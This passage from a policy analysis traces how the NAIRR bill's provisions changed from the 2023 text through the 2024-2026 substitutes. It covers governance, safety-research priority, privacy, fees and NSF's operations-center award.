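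The text does not define "significant percentage", so the operator would choose the share. If the NAIRR had 50 million server hours a year, a 5 percent share would be 2.5 million hours, enough by the Task Force's figures for four teams working at the scale of GPT-3. A 30 percent share would support 24. The bill does not require the operator to publish the share it chooses or to report whether it met that share.

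The list of topics is a bigger problem because all three rules use it and it ends with "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest". Research on cancer or flood forecasting could easily qualify, so an operator could meet the required percentage without giving any computing time to AI safety. Applicants would also have a reason to describe ordinary projects in terms of safety or the public interest, and the text has no test for a project's "primary focus" beyond those words.

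The priority covers only computing, so it would not help a safety researcher who needed confidential data or a place in a busy testbed. It is still stronger than the Task Force's draft, which had no priority by subject. The plan had a general goal of advancing trustworthy AI, but it gave priority to academic researchers, especially those in underserved communities. Under the 2023 text, a startup's project on AI security could rank above a university project on a more efficient training method.

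### Security and sensitive data

Section 5604(d) requires minimum security rules for everyone who interacts with the NAIRR. These rules must be consistent with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing digital security risks. The operator may choose to add stricter levels of security and access.

The Task Force's draft bill also made extra levels optional, but its plan called for at least two zones. NAIRR-Open would serve classes and ordinary research. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected information, such as medical records, in closed computing environments under common security controls. The plan would also apply the "Five Safes", a framework for controlling access to sensitive data. Under this framework, reviewers approve the project and the people, who complete training and sign security agreements. The work takes place in a controlled setting, the data include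 protections against identifying individuals, and the operator checks what leaves the system.

The hospital team in the earlier example would work in NAIRR-Secure under the plan. Under the 2023 text, the operator would have to decide whether to create such a zone. Without one, the operator might have to keep the most sensitive datasets out of the NAIRR. The Task Force expected even its own version to open with public data only, because the legal work for sensitive data takes longer.

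The sponsors added a separate research security provision to the draft. The NAIRR must follow National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, a January 2021 directive on protecting government-supported research from foreign interference. One of the operator's leaders must oversee compliance.

### Scientific integrity and public information

The operator must develop and publish guidance on scientific integrity, including concerns about the effects of research that the NAIRR makes possible. It must also develop guidance on how to report violations. Users, staff, advisers, employees of resource providers and members of the public could report violations confidentially or anonymously. The text does not assign anyone to investigate the reports, and it does not itself protect people who make them from retaliation.

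The public might also struggle to find out what there was to report. The Task Force's draft required a public list of every project, updated at least every three months, with the researchers' names and descriptions of their data, questions and methods. The sponsors dropped this requirement, along with clauses to encourage open-source software and public access to research results. The 2023 text requires public reports on the NAIRR's resources and performance, but not on individual projects.

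### Fees

The operator may charge for access only under a fee schedule that includes a free tier, though the schedule need not be published. Prices can differ by type of user and organization, so a startup could pay more than a student. Eligible users may also buy extra resources at a price based on cost. The schedule must keep research as the NAIRR's primary purpose.

The size of the free tier would depend on appropriations, expected costs and demand. If Congress provided little money, the operator could offer each user a few free hours and charge for the rest. That would comply with the text, but researchers without grants would gain little from it. The Task Force wanted federal money to pay for most use and proposed using fees to expand capacity. The 2023 text has no rule on how the operator must spend the fees.

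## How the design changed in the rewrites of 2024 to 2026

Committees and sponsors produced five more versions of the bill between July 2024 and June 2026. The two from 2026 are much shorter than the 2023 text and leave more decisions to NSF. None of the five had become law by September 2026, when NSF chose an organization to run the NAIRR.

| Feature | 2023 text | Senate substitute (2024) | House substitute (2024) | H.R. 2385 (2025) | S. 4441 (2026) | House substitute (2026) |
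|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must create the NAIRR | Within a year | Within a year | If the pilot succeeds and money is available | Within a year | Within a year | If the pilot succeeds |
| Steering Subcommittee | Approves the plan | None | Mostly advises NSF | Approves the plan | None | None |
| Program Management Office | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside operator | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
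| Audits of research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not on civil rights | No | No |
| Priority for safety and public-interest research | Mandatory | None | Optional | Mandatory | None | None |
| Scientific-integrity guidance | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Authorized sum | None | None | $430 million a year | None | None | None |

### The Senate substitute of 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee kept the findings, the one-year deadline and nearly all the required resources, but it removed the Steering Subcommittee. Under its substitute, which the Senate printed in December 2024, the Program Management Office would approve the operating plan, set the performance indicators and choose the operator. The office would consult other agencies on the budget and funding calls, but those agencies would have no formal power over either.

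This settles most doubts about who decides. It also removes the clause that authorized agencies on the Subcommittee to give the NAIRR resources or money. The Office would still coordinate these contributions, but each agency would need another legal basis for making them. The committee also dropped the minimum of three employees, which leaves the Office with no guaranteed staff even though it would have more work.

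The substitute would improve public reporting. The Office's annual report would go to a committee in each chamber of Congress as well as to OSTP and the public, and it would list the projects that used the NAIRR, as the Task Force had wanted. The substitute would also make the Advisory Committees optional and end their exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A court could still decide that that Act doesn't cover them, since the bill would no longer require them.

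The committee removed all three rules that favored research on safety and the public interest, so an AI safety team would compete for computing time on the same terms as everyone else. The committee also cut the section on scientific integrity, including the confidential channel for reporting violations, but it kept the reviews and audits for privacy, ethics, civil rights and civil liberties.

The rewrites add several provisions that the 2023 text lacked. The operator would have to set up an application process and encourage open-source software, including software that users write with NAIRR resources. The Office could keep the fees it collects and spend them on the NAIRR without a further appropriation. Congress and agencies of the legislative and judicial branches would become eligible organizations, so a federal court employee with a mission need could apply.

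### The House substitute of 2024

The House Science Committee's rewrite made the whole resource conditional. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from California, offered the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024), which directs NSF to establish the NAIRR only if the NSF Director determines that the NAIRR pilot "is successful" and Congress provides money. NSF would therefore not have to create an institution it couldn't pay for. However, the text sets no deadline and no test of success, and NSF would be judging a pilot it leads. A Director who wanted to spend the money elsewhere could avoid establishing the NAIRR by never making the determination.

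The House committee kept the Steering Subcommittee and removed the Program Management Office, the reverse of what the Senate committee had done. The Director of NSF would oversee the NAIRR directly and would co-chair the Subcommittee with the Director of OSTP and a third member who changes every year. The Subcommittee could review the budget and make recommendations on the operating plan and the choice of operator, but would no longer approve the plan. It would still give the operator direction on allocating resources. NSF would also work with the operator on allocation, so the operator could still receive conflicting instructions.

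The House substitute weakens oversight of the operator. It replaces the yearly assessment with evaluation "on a periodic basis" and has no rule on replacing an operator that performs badly.

Other changes affect users:

- The operator "may" favor projects on safety and other public-interest topics, but no longer has to reserve a share of computing for them.
- The exclusion covers people who work for foreign "entities" of concern as well as governments. NSF must issue guidance on it but no longer has to enforce it.
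- The testbed provisions cover more than NIST's own facilities.
- NSF must reach out to schools and colleges, with priority for groups underrepresented in science, including people from rural areas.

This is the only version of the bill that authorizes a sum. NSF could receive up to $430 million for each fiscal year from 2025 to 2030, or $2.58 billion in total. That is $70 million, or about 3 percent, less than the plan's $2.65 billion budget. The real gap is larger because the plan used 2022 dollars and the bill makes no allowance for inflation. All the money would go to NSF, whereas the plan proposed funding several agencies.

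Both substitutes expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The two committees had agreed that the 2023 text had too many federal bodies but disagreed about which one to remove.

### H.R. 2385 as introduced in 2025

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on March 26, 2025. The bill mostly returns to the 2023 text. It restores the Subcommittee, the Office, the mandatory Advisory Committees and the computing priority, and it drops the pilot condition and the $430 million. The Subcommittee would review the budget instead of requesting it.

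The sponsors deleted references to civil rights and civil liberties from five provisions: the expertise of the operator's staff, training for new users, the review of resources, the review and audit of research, and the topics that get priority. The words remain in the heading of section 5604(b), but a heading doesn't normally create a duty. If a hospital's model worked badly for one ethnic group, an auditor could still raise the problem as a matter of ethics or trustworthiness. The bill would no longer require the auditor to treat it as a civil-rights issue, though existing civil-rights laws would still apply.

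The rewritten bill removes "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" from the NAIRR's first purpose and replaces outreach to underrepresented groups with general outreach to increase participation in science and technology. It still includes the finding that AI research lacks diversity, however.

A new section 5605 would let the NAIRR accept "cash, services, and personal property" from the private sector. Personal property means things other than land and buildings, such as servers. The section doesn't limit the size of gifts or require their disclosure. It also doesn't stop a donor from selling cloud computing to the NAIRR or bidding to operate it.

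The bill also contains two drafting errors. It defines the NAIRR by reference to section 5601(g), which doesn't exist; the 2023 text correctly cites section 5106(g). It also cites the old location of the list of excluded countries, which Congress had moved three months earlier. Read literally, the exclusion would not apply to any country.

### S. 4441

The U.S. Senate bill of April 2026 corrects the reference to the country list and makes much deeper cuts. It has no findings and no Steering Subcommittee. The NAIRR's two purposes would be to advance AI research (including research that uses AI) and to develop AI skills in the workforce. The NAIRR would connect researchers and educators to resources from federal agencies, state governments and nongovernmental organizations.

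The Program Management Office would be part of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which handles shared research computing. It would develop the budget, coordinate contributions, write policies and, "as needed", delegate work to one or more nongovernmental organizations. NSF could therefore run the NAIRR itself or divide the work among several contractors. The bill requires a public annual report but doesn't list what must be in it, and it drops the independent assessment.

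The rewrites removed the section on privacy, ethics and civil liberties and the minimum cybersecurity rules. This bill would not require the Office or a contractor to check a medical dataset for privacy problems or to audit a model that a user had trained on it. General privacy law would still apply, and NSF could write its own rules. Research security is the only such area where the bill still sets detailed duties.

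The list of required resources is shorter, but NSF's duty to provide them is no longer subject to the availability of appropriations. As written, the bill would require NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year and supply computing, data, software, models, testbeds and educational resources even if Congress added no money.

The eligibility rules stay close to those in the Senate substitute. The Directors of NSF and OSTP could approve a single organization instead of a whole category. Oddly, an organization they approved would not have to be based in the United States, although its researchers would. The Director of NSF would also have to set up an advisory committee, exempt from the advisory committee law, for the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure as a whole.

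### The House substitute of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to report H.R. 2385 to the full House. It had first replaced the text with a substitute from Obernolte. The House Science Committee describes the substitute's changes as "conforming and technical", the same phrase it uses for the other substitutes in its summary of that meeting. For this bill the phrase is misleading. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) removes most of the structure that Obernolte and Beyer had brought back a year earlier:

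- **Steering Subcommittee:** removed. NSF would coordinate with the whole Interagency Committee when it establishes the NAIRR, and the agencies on that committee could contribute resources or funding.
- **Program Management Office:** removed. The Director of NSF would oversee the NAIRR.
- **Operating Entity:** optional. The Director "may" choose a nongovernmental organization through a competition.
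- **Advisory Committees:** removed.
- **Privacy and civil rights:** partly restored. The Director must set policies on the NAIRR's resources and review them for ethics, privacy, security, safety, civil rights and civil liberties. The audits of research and the review of applications on these matters are gone.
- **Computing priority, scientific integrity and minimum cybersecurity rules:** removed.
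- **Money:** no authorized sum. NSF could keep any fees, but the section on cash donations is gone.

The committee also brought back the 2024 condition that NSF must first find the pilot successful, again without a deadline or a definition of success.

The bill requires only the operator to maintain the portal, train new users and publish an annual report on performance. Making the operator optional means that NSF could run the NAIRR itself, and the bill would then require no one to do these things. NSF would still have to publish a summary of the available resources.

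The privacy provision has a similar flaw. It requires the Director to review resources "pursuant to section 5603", but that section now covers only eligibility, open-source guidelines, fees and research security. In the 2024 House substitute, section 5603 contained the review and audit rules. The committee seems to have copied the reference without the rules, so NSF would have to decide how strict the review should be.

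The substitute also replaces the exclusion of individuals who work for certain foreign governments with a rule that an eligible organization "may not operate within a foreign country of concern". Someone who works for the Chinese government but also has a post at a U.S. university could qualify under this rule, although other research-security laws might still apply. A U.S. university with a campus in China could lose access for all its researchers. The text doesn't define "operate". It separately requires the NAIRR operator's staff to be U.S. citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents.

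The committee adopted one amendment to the substitute, from Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) adds interoperability, meaning that resources work across different platforms, to guidelines that encourage open source "to the extent practicable". It also extends those guidelines to resources that outside parties contribute, though a company that donated access to a closed model could ignore them. The committee's summary overstates the amendment by describing it as ensuring that NAIRR resources are interoperable.

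### What NSF has built without the statute

NSF has gone ahead with much of this design under its existing powers. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for proposals to run the NAIRR, describes the pilot as a partnership with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. They contribute computing, data, models and software. In its first 18 months the pilot reached more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports about 900 in all 50 states after two and a half years. These figures count teams and educators, and many students have also used the pilot, but it is still far smaller than the Task Force's first stage, which would have served at least 25,000 people.

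NSF issued the call on September 2, 2025, on the recommendation of the White House's AI Action Plan. It offered one award of up to $35 million over up to five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. Universities, nonprofits, companies and federally funded research centers could apply. A Program Management Office inside the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure would supervise the center, and partner agencies would advise on strategy through a steering committee. S. 4441, introduced seven months later, puts its own Program Management Office in the same part of NSF.

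On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego announced that it had won the full $35 million. It will lead the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin, which had a member on the Task Force. The competition took a year from call to award, about twice as long as the Task Force had allowed.

The center will build a single portal, support and train users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. It must also convene a forum of users who elect their own chair and board, something no version of the bill requires. According to NSF, it will coordinate with new state and regional computing hubs. NSF will review its performance after 24 months and could renew the award for another five years.

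The center cannot use the award to buy computing for researchers, carry out research, or run competitions for new resources. Its budget averages $7 million a year. The Task Force plan set aside $310 million for the operator's first five years, or $62 million a year, about nine times as much. The comparison is rough because NSF pays other teams for some of the pilot's operations. The award covers only coordination, so the amount of computing available will depend on what agencies fund separately and what companies donate.

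If the House substitute became law, NSF could probably meet its main condition easily. The agency already says the pilot has shown "both the demand for and the impact of" a national approach. It is slightly less clear whether the new center could serve as the Operating Entity, because the bill requires a nongovernmental organization and both partners belong to state universities. The bill doesn't define that term, but Senator Heinrich's summary of the 2023 version listed universities as possible operators, so its sponsors evidently meant to include them.

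### Status in December 2026

As of early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists the June 25 committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 2385 and counts 35 sponsors, 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans. S. 4441 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. No later action on either bill is known as of early December. To enact either bill, both chambers would have to agree on a single text before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, including whether to keep the pilot condition and the privacy review.
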